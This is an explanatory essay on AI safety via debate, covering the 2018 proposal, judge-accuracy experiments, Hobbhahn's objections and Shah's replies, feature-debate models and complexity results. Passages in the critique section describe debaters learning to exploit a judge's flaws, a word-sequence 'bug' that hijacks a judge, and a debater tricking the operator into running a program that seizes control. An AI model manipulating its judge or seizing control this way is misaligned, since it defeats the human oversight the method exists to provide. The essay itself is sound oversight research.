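# Can AI debate be more reliable than its human judge?

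## How AI debate works and what it asks of the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge who knows or understands less than they do picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to get honest answers to questions too hard for people to check unaided. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict, which is why much of the dispute about debate concerns the judge.

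### When people can no longer check the work

Many current language models learn from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model is trained to get high scores. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, and whether it is truthful is left to chance.

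Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as making an unfamiliar robot do a backflip, are ones a person can't do but can recognise when done successfully. Tasks are harder still when an answer can have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, and then someone has to point that out, and so on. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches something the person can decide.

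Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days, and produces something like a scientific paper. Such a paper is easy enough to read, but it is harder to know whether to reward it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge an autonomous agent's full output directly.

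### The game

The 2018 proposal has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

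The judge works from instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward can be all or nothing, or it can depend on the judge's confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which a judge who is 75% sure of one answer gives its defender a small reward and the opponent a small penalty.

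The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure, because this judge would have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

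Each debater must pick the single most damaging reply and stay with it, rather than list everything relevant to the choice, such as Alaska's pleasant summers or Bali's beaches. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to her opening. These rules keep the exchange short enough for a person to read, though they penalize changing one's mind, which is a virtue in a friendly discussion.

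Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain how one short exchange can be evidence about a question with thousands of relevant considerations. Suppose that AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, recommends a move. A novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove, the first can respond, and by the end of the game the novice only has to compare the scores. Whether the original move is good depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to show to anyone. A single game is only one path through that tree, but it is evidence about the whole because two strong players will each have steered towards the branches where the opponent was weakest.

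The analogy leaves out the fact that human judges make mistakes. AlphaZero's training is a debate judged by the rules of Go instead of a person, as described in the 2018 paper, and those rules always identify the correct winner. A person can pick the wrong winner when judging arguments about a vacation, and more easily when judging arguments about a research result.

The proposal for debate in words rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to an equally able opponent who exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. In game-theoretic terms, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone). Irving and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and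 fail in others, though they also offer theorems about idealised judges in its support.

The proposed method for approaching that equilibrium is self-play, the procedure that produced AlphaZero. One network repeatedly argues both sides and learns from the verdicts. Each side always faces an opponent of equal strength, so the debates get harder as the network improves. The proposal also describes a way self-play could fail. Once both debaters become honest, they have no lies to expose and lose the habit of exposing them, so one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

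### The pixel experiment

The original paper contains one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image and reveal a handful of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge who sees only those pixels. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither can misreport a pixel, but the player arguing for the false digit may choose pixels that mislead. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits better fits the revealed pixels.

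The judge was an image classifier rather than a person. The researchers trained it beforehand to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, then left it unchanged. The players used a search algorithm instead of a trained model, and it tried out 10,000 continuations against the judge before choosing each move. In the stricter version, the liar had to name the false digit in advance. To make the test hard for the honest player, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

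| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures for debate give the share of images on which the honest player won. A liar who must commit to a lie in advance is much easier to catch than one who can adapt it to each new pixel. The lies that still succeeded clustered on a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy, probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

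This is modest evidence for debate. The experiment had no condition in which one player chose the pixels alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the contest and how much from having the pixels chosen by players who had seen the image. And the judge was a classifier, which, unlike a person, has no prior opinions and can't be bored or charmed. The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. They found it extremely difficult to lie in that game, but they played only informally and left proper tests with human judges to others.

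### What the verdict is for

The 2018 proposal uses the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, rather than to get the judge an answer. Once training is over, the system can state its answer with no debate and no judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same distinction for oversight methods in general: some people want a training method that makes honesty a model's best strategy, while others want a check that catches a finished model when it says something false.

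A judge's mistake in a single case affects only that case, but when the verdicts train a system, the mistake also affects later answers, including ones the judge will never see. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward the system had earned. Deciding cases and training the system can also overlap. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing both debate and retraining for as long as the system is in use, so the judge would still be needed after the initial training.

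Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. They proposed checking the model by showing the same debates to it and to people. People may reach the wrong verdict, and the model may also predict their verdicts incorrectly, so Buhl and colleagues ask for separate evidence on each problem. They argue that random errors of either kind should average out over training, but systematic errors will not.

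Recent experiments often use a model as the judge without trying to make it imitate a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of mathematics problems, a smaller Gemini model votes eight times on each exchange between a solver and a critic, and the share of votes sets the reward. The judge model stays fixed during training, and the reward uses no human verdicts. This setup is cheap and repeatable, and it mimics a future in which each generation of models helps to supervise the next, but it gives little evidence about how people would judge.

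### Three requirements

A judge can fail at this job in three separate ways.

An *aligned* judge tries to reward the true or better answer, according to the values the system should serve. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the opposite kind of judge, who has no personal stake in the truth and picks whichever answer benefits them financially or helps their political party. Its author later withdrew most of this worry, after the researcher Rohin Shah objected that judges in AI safety work would be people with good intentions and clear incentives.

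A *capable* judge can follow the arguments and correctly decide the points the debate comes down to. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference about objects called functors. The judge doesn't have to know what a functor is, but does have to see whether the last line of the inference follows from the three before it. A judge who can't see that isn't capable, however sincere, and neither is one who can check any three statements in a row but can't keep track of an argument over a hundred.

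A *well-informed* judge has, or can check, the facts on which the verdict depends. Suppose two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not. If the judge can never see the coin, a debate about heads or tails is useless, even if the judge is well-meaning and intelligent. This is why players in the pixel game could not misreport a pixel.

Debate should require less ability and information from the judge, because the debaters narrow a large question to a small one and supply the evidence, but its five steps do not make a judge well-intentioned.

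### How experiments measure judging

Researchers can only score a judge on questions whose answers they already know, so they test debate on questions that don't require it. They usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, although the original proposal lets debaters choose their answers. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answer. With two options, a judge who guesses at random scores 50% on average.

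That number means little without a comparison. The simplest is the unaided baseline, the judge's score without any help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gets this from a "naive" judge who sees only the question and the two options, and adds an "expert" judge with the full source text as a rough ceiling. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead asks each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

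A second comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system is assigned a right or wrong answer and argues for it while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which the judge hears from one expert who can't be trusted and who argues for a false answer exactly half the time. They gave the consultant twice as much space as each debater, so that judges in both conditions saw the same amount of argument per round.

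Researchers disagree about whether consultancy is a fair baseline. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it weak because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time. One remedy is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks correct. Beating this baseline is stronger evidence for debate. Elasky and colleagues use a version of open consultancy, and their debates also allow the critic to agree with the answer under discussion.

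Accuracy has a flaw of its own. Imagine a judge who believes whatever a freely answering AI system says. Current models usually tell the truth on easy questions, so this judge would score very well while supervising nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Their "agent score difference" is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

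where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a system argue for that. The two come from different conversations and need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, a mild incentive to be honest. The credulous judge would give both systems full belief and score zero. For debates in which two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure amounts to judge accuracy again, so the choice matters most for comparisons with consultancy.

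To test debate, researchers need debaters who are stronger than the judge. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of ones who reason better. Most later studies did the same. In this set-up, called information asymmetry, the debaters can read material that the judge cannot, typically a long science-fiction story, and they support their claims with short quotations that the software verifies. Background knowledge hardly helps the judge, because the stories are fiction. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident. But Bowman points out a limit to this set-up. If the debate goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can ignore the arguments and just read it.

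Hiding a text from the judge also severely tests only one of the three requirements, because it withholds information from the judge without making the judge less able. For that reason, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability, and Carro and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate specialist topics before non-experts and weaker models. Some experiments train the debaters on an AI judge's verdicts, including the 2026 DeepMind study and early work at Anthropic that Bowman described. But no model learned from the verdicts in the main experiments of Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. The debaters in those experiments were people, or models that followed a prompt, sometimes with a step that picked or improved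 their drafts. The results therefore measure how well judges decide debates, and only indirectly what a system would learn from being judged.

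## The view that debate moves the alignment problem onto the judge

Debaters in training learn from verdicts, so what they learn depends on who gives the verdicts. Critics conclude that debate doesn't solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In their view it swaps that problem for another one, finding a judge who is aligned, capable and well informed. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

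1. A debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict.
2. Training therefore strengthens whatever wins verdicts, honest or not.
3. A true answer wins only where it convinces this particular judge, after both debaters have argued as well as they can.
4. So debate's guarantee of honest answers is no better than the judge.

The need for an aligned judge comes from premise 1. Suppose a company asks two debaters whether its new drug is safe, and the judge would like the answer to be yes. The debater who argues that the drug is safe earns reward for telling the judge what the judge hoped to hear, and nothing in the procedure besides the judge's decision rewards the opponent for being right. The needs for ability and information come from premise 3, because even a well-meaning judge may be unable to follow the argument for the true answer or to check the fact that would settle the debate.

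Premise 2 makes all of these requirements harder to meet. A judge who goes wrong on one out of every hundred kinds of argument would look excellent in a random sample of debates. But a debater that trains against this judge over thousands of rounds gains by using that kind of argument whenever it can.

Premise 1 just describes the method, and premise 3 follows almost directly from what it means to win. Premise 2 is an idealisation, since debaters may never discover a trick during training that would have worked. Only experiments can show how often they learn to exploit a judge. Still, a method for supervising very capable systems shouldn't rely on those systems failing to find such tricks.

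### Hobbhahn's objections and Shah's replies

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 essay *The limits of AI safety via debate* lists six assumptions behind the method, most of them about the judge. Hobbhahn thought debate was promising overall. He wrote the essay in about five hours as a course project and revised it twice as Rohin Shah replied in the comments. The essay keeps the original claims beside the concessions, so readers can easily see which objections survived.

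The main example is a time traveller who goes back to 1800 and tells a stranger, "Today I played Fortnite" (a video game). The traveller must convince the stranger that this is true, while an opponent who knows just as much argues the opposite. The traveller apparently has to establish electricity, then computers, then the internet, and the stranger can't verify any of them. The contest also looks lopsided, because the traveller has to show both that playing Fortnite is possible and that it plausibly happened, while the opponent only has to defeat one of those claims.

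Shah answered that the stranger doesn't need to understand electricity, only to find the traveller's claim about it more plausible than the opponent's denial. When a claim rests on two others, the opponent must also choose which one to dispute and can't return to the other later, so the debate follows a single path however many branches the full argument has. Hobbhahn accepted this but was still unsure whether some versions of debate would allow backtracking.

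Hobbhahn also suspected that some judges could never understand certain ideas, perhaps including string theory, no matter how finely a debater broke them down. Shah replied that a judge whose general reasoning ability passes a certain threshold can in principle follow any idea through debate. Hobbhahn accepted this in principle but still expected practical difficulties with problems that would take many generations to explain.

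Hobbhahn's worries about the judge's motives went beyond bribery and partisanship. Some judges just want to get the debate over with, others hide their confusion in front of colleagues, and groups may refuse to consider certain conclusions at all. Hobbhahn's example was that in many social circles in 2020, a debater arguing that Covid might have come from a laboratory would have lost by default. Hobbhahn largely withdrew these worries too, accepting Shah's point that judges in AI safety work would mean well.

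The most persistent objections were about persuasion. A false explanation can be much shorter than the true one. For example, the claim that tariffs benefit a country's economy takes one sentence to state, but rebutting it requires some knowledge of economics. Shah answered that the opponent can always point out why things aren't that simple. Hobbhahn found this plausible for well-intentioned judges but less so for the general public, and remained more doubtful than Shah that even the best human judges would always reach the more rational answer.

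Hobbhahn then imagined a debate in which current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The liar can argue within the familiar theory and sound sensible, while the honest debater has to introduce an unfamiliar one. If the judge stops listening too early, the liar wins. Shah convinced Hobbhahn that the honest side has an easier task than this suggests, because it can first expose inconsistencies in the familiar theory and then introduce the new one gradually. The two agreed that debate's success depends on the 2018 proposal's hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

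By the end, Hobbhahn had withdrawn or weakened nearly every objection. But Shah's replies describe a judge who means well, reasons above some threshold and listens for long enough. If Shah is right, suitable judges are easier to find than Hobbhahn feared. That is consistent with the argument in the numbered steps, which is only that debate needs such a judge.

Someone must also appoint these judges and make sure their incentives don't bias them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and a forum user transcribed the debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky opened by saying that the wider problem of superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them.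 Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's statement is broader than the argument about judges. If it is true, it weakens Shah's reply about motives, which assumes that the same institutions can be trusted to pick and supervise the judges. But the statement only shows how far apart Yudkowsky and Shah are, and gives an outsider no reason to side with either.

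### Flaws that no counterargument can reach

Shah's replies, like the 2018 proposal, assume that the honest debater can undo the liar's work by talking to the judge. In a forum discussion of debate, one participant asked what would happen if the judge had a flaw like a buffer overflow, a software bug. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites memory the program relies on. An attacker who crafts the excess carefully can take control of the machine. If some sequence of words did something similar to a judge, the honest debater's explanation would be useless because the judge would no longer be weighing arguments.

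The participant defending debate had assumed that misleading a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. The objector pointed out that this assumption rules out a large class of possible flaws in advance, and could find no argument for it in the original paper. The defender had little to add. One could let the honest debater ask the judge to stop listening without explaining why, but a liar who was losing could make the same request.

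This objection supports premise 3 in a way that Hobbhahn's examples do not. The stranger from 1800 lacks knowledge, and more debate can supply some of it. But more debate doesn't fix a bug in the judge, and it gives the liar more chances to trigger it. Nobody in the discussion showed that people have such bugs, so the objection raises a possibility that the defence of debate has to rule out, without showing how likely it is.

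Another forum contributor took premise 2 further, noting that arguing is only one way to bring about a verdict. A sufficiently capable debater might trick the person running the debate into executing a program that seizes control and then settles the debate in that debater's favour. The opponent has a reason to prevent this, but also to try it first. The contributor compared the debaters to two basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may collide and bounce away, but if scoring isn't too hard, one of them will probably score. The proposed remedy was to seal the judge in a room and end the debate when the judge leaves, so that nothing the judge did outside could affect the result.

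The same contributor was not very worried about judges who merely can't follow the arguments. If debates are safe to run, researchers can try them and adjust the rules until judges can follow, or give up on the approach. Someone replied in the thread that people need to know now which approaches could work, and that debate is unlikely to be safe at all if its honest answers can't keep up with what a malicious AI system can do. Debate relies on aligned AI systems to guide the training, and if those are too weak, the system being trained may end up willing and able to kill people. On this view, the danger would remain even if nobody else were building AI.

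### A near-perfect judge with limited patience

These objections all rely on imagined judges, and it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from the judge's faults and how much from debate itself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which the judge has almost no faults. The model, called feature debate, generalises the pixel experiment.

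In the model, a world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. The two debaters see the whole world, but the judge starts out knowing only how probable each world is. The debaters choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has spoken *N* times. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate and would penalise a lie that the opponent pointed out.

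After the 2*N* statements, the judge works out the expected value of *f* given everything revealed. Call this final belief *b*. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the reward of debater 1 is

|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and debater 2 gets the negative of that. Whoever's answer is closer to the judge's belief wins. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*.

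Kovařík and Carey consider a judge who wants the truth, hears only true statements, and draws the correct inference from each. The judge's only defect is being unable to take in more than 2*N* statements. They prove that when the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. They also prove that when the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible in the worst world, and for some questions it is one half on average.

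A true answer can lose when the question is a conjunction, meaning that it asks whether several things are all true. Suppose the question is whether four features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all 1, and they are. The honest debater answers 1 and the liar answers 0. Before anyone speaks, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1/16, which doubles each time the honest debater reveals a relevant feature. The liar has no helpful feature to reveal and talks about irrelevant ones instead, so the outcome depends on how long the judge will listen.

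| Statements per debater | Judge's final belief that all four are 1 | Honest debater's reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | −0.75 | Liar |
| 2 | 1/4 | −0.5 | Liar |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | Coin toss |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | Honest debater |

When each debater makes two statements, the judge hears two facts that favour the true answer and none that favour the false one, but still sides with the liar. This is the correct inference from those facts. If the debaters could answer with any number between 0 and 1, the best answer for both would be 1/4, because that will be the judge's final belief, even though the truth is 1. The judge does worse on larger questions. With ten features and five statements per debater, the judge's final belief in the truth is 1/32.

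This repeats Hobbhahn's complaint about the time traveller, that one side has to prove everything while the other only has to deny it. Shah answered that the denier must choose which part to dispute, but the model contains no such rule. Adding one would reverse the result. If the liar had to name the feature that is supposedly 0, and the debate were then limited to that feature, the honest debater would reveal it and win with a single statement. Similarly, liars in the pixel experiment did much worse when they had to name their false digit in advance. The same judge can therefore be reliable or unreliable depending on the rules of the debate.

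Debate fails differently on other questions, such as whether the number of 1s among the relevant features is odd. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's probability that the number is odd stays at exactly 1/2 until the last relevant feature is revealed. If the debate ends before then, both debaters do best to answer 1/2, which is never true. When 1s are rare, the judge becomes confident but keeps changing sides. For example, suppose there are five features, each with a 1% chance of being 1, and all five happen to be 1. The judge's belief that the number is odd starts at 5%, then moves to 96%, 3% and 98% as the first three features are revealed, and the debater who speaks last can choose where it stops.

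A liar can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one feature reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. The liar points to the problem, the judge's belief in the truth drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to point out the fix. In a harsher version, the fix takes several turns, so one misleading point uses up much of the debate. In Hobbhahn's similar physics example, the judge stops listening before the honest side has finished.

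Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The evidence then adds up when belief is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim). Each debater presents the strongest points first, the speaking order makes no difference, and the judge can stop as soon as the side that is behind can no longer catch up. But a judge with limited patience can still be misled. Suppose an undecided judge faces a true answer with a hundred weak points in its favour, each worth 0.1, and a false answer with three strong ones, each worth 1. All the evidence adds up to 10 − 3 = 7, which makes the true answer more than 99.9% likely. If each side may make only three points, the total is 0.3 − 3 = −2.7, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of about 6%.

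Under this model, designers could also test a debate without knowing the right answer by holding it again with the speaking order reversed. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Passing the test proves little, though, because in the conjunction example with two statements for each debater, the liar wins whoever goes first.

Features and probabilities are very different from arguments in words, and Kovařík and Carey chose the simplest model that would show each effect. They also looked mainly at the worst possible worlds. In the four-feature example, "no" is the right answer for fifteen of the sixteen possible combinations, and even a short debate reaches it in all fifteen. The failures are still informative because none of them result from the judge's poor values, bad reasoning or false testimony. They suggest that some questions would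 be too hard for any judge who has to stop listening at some point, unless the rules of the debate compensate for that limit.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"Debate is no better than the judge" can mean two things. The weak version is that a bad enough judge makes debate unreliable. The strong version is that debate cannot improve on the judge's unaided judgement, so a judge who would get a question wrong alone will also get it wrong after hearing both sides.

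The premises support the weak claim. If reward follows the verdict and the judge reliably prefers a certain kind of falsehood, training pushes the debaters towards that falsehood, and more capable debaters will find it more easily. The claim is less trivial than it sounds, because a judge can be "bad enough" without being biased or stupid. In the conjunction example, the judge is bad enough because it will hear only two statements from each side when the question needs four.

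The strong claim does not follow. Premise 3 is about what convinces the judge after the debaters have argued, while the strong claim is about what the judge would have thought without them. The argument also needs the premise that deciding the debate is at least as hard for the judge as answering the question alone. Debate is an attempt to make that premise false, so a critic can't assume it.

The strong claim is false for some questions in Kovařík and Carey's model, so it is wrong as a claim about debate in general. One example is the earlier question of whether the number of 1s is odd, with four features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alone, the judge can check one feature and has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the debaters have four statements each, the honest one reveals all four features and the judge knows the answer for certain, without having become any cleverer.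 The contest matters because a single adviser assigned the false answer would keep at least one relevant feature hidden and leave the judge at 50%. The judge in this example lacks only information, so the example can't show whether debate also makes up for a lack of ability.

The view can still hold in particular cases. If two debaters argue about a coin that the judge can never see, the judge does no better than before. Debate also doesn't help a judge who can't decide even the smallest point to which the debaters reduce a question. The premises do establish a different kind of limit, which is that the verdicts that train the debaters are only as reliable as the judge is after hearing the best case for each side. How high that limit is for real people depends on how accurately they judge actual debates, which can't be determined from the structure of the rewards.

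## The view that a limited judge can oversee stronger debaters

Supporters of debate reply that judging can be far easier than answering. A judge who could never answer a question alone may still decide a debate about it correctly, because each exchange narrows the dispute. The argument comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. In the proofs behind it, the judge can look up any relevant fact but has too little time to combine them all, so the argument applies to judges who lack ability rather than information.

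### What a judge with little time can check

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, while the debaters have unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. For a question of length 100, the cube is a million, while exponential growth can give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

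Such a judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. With evidence from an adviser, the judge can also answer those in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are slow to find. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number has a factor of exactly 300 digits. The judge may be unable to find one, but an adviser can name it and the judge can do the division. The adviser doesn't have to be honest, because a false factor fails the check.

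Other questions seem to have no short evidence of this kind. To show that the first player can force a win in a board game, an adviser would need to list a winning reply to everything the opponent might do. Two debaters can instead play a single game, as in the Go example. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether the first player can force a win.

A single adviser can show that there is an *x* for which some quick check succeeds. If an opponent can reply, the claim becomes that there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the check succeeds. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

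Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger, but nobody has proved that it contains even one problem outside NP. If the two classes were the same, a single adviser could provide short evidence for any question that a perfectly played debate can settle, and this argument for a second debater would fail.

Irving and colleagues describe the results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit how capable the trained system becomes.

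### A false count of primes

One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how the judge can do so little work. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. Under the rules, she must give a separate count for each half of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he disputes, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

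| Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 3 from 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 2 from 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 1 from 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 is prime |

The judge checks that each pair of halves adds up to the claim above it, then checks that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Wherever she hid the extra prime, at least one half would always be false, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. If she had said six and split the count truthfully, every half would have been correct, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number.

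Doubling the range adds only one row to the table. A count up to about a million takes 20 rows, and a count up to 2¹⁰⁰, which nobody could go through number by number, takes 100. So debate can make up for the judge's lack of ability, at least in this idealised setting. That setting also has the rule missing from Kovařík and Carey's model, where the liar could deny a conjunction without saying which part was false.

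For the method to work, the judge must be right about the number 15, and Bob must know which half is wrong at every stage. He knows this only if he can count the primes himself.

### Why one adviser may not be enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single adviser can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, provided the judge may ask randomly chosen follow-up questions. A second debater is still useful because Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and many of the steps that matter in AI oversight have none. Whether a contract clause is fair, for example, depends on what a careful person would say about it. Theorists model such a person as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem fails in general once a computation can consult an oracle, while the debate theorem still holds.

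Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this reason for adding a second debater but object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, the right incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth, none of which is guaranteed. They construct methods with a single adviser for computations that are *robust*, meaning the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample. If a conclusion could only be false when more than 1% of the judgements behind it are false, 300 random checks will miss the problem about 5% of the time. The full methods also have to stop the adviser from changing its claims after learning which steps the judge will check.

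Chen and colleagues point out that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right isn't worth much. That is fair for many everyday questions, but a single misplaced clause can ruin a contract, and random checks would probably miss it. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no single-adviser method can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle, because in the most fragile cases the judge would have to check every answer. A second debater is most useful in these cases, since it can point directly to the one bad clause.

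### How much human judgement a debate needs

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially many computational steps to win, which no real system can perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement. In its model, the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

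In the basic method, Alice writes her whole argument step by step, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A person supervising an AI system that drafts contracts would read a few sentences per contract, whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. During training, the debaters predict what people would say about all the other steps, which takes no human time. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob finds no flaw.

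Human answers vary, so the 2023 paper also covers judges who answer partly at random. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than *K*δ. The number of judgements needed then grows with *K*², whatever the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require estimating the share of raters who give a particular answer to within 1/600, and the formula for the sample size gives about 20 million judgements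 on the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but gives little indication of how many a real debate would need.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work differently, by how many bits (zeros or ones) the judge must read from the question and the debate. Suppose Alice carries out a computation with *m* elementary operations and writes down the result of each. Bob names one operation whose result he says is wrong. The judge reads log₂ *m* bits to locate it, then three more for its two inputs and claimed result. The total is log₂ *m* + 3, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

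They prove that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of a question of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, because a judge who reads fewer can't reach every part of the question. For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 bits, however complex the problem is, but this is the minimum, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If checking the debate took *n*² operations, the formula would give 43. That is still very little reading, and the judge uses most of it only to find where to look.

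Each of these results holds only for a certain kind of judge and certain kinds of debaters.

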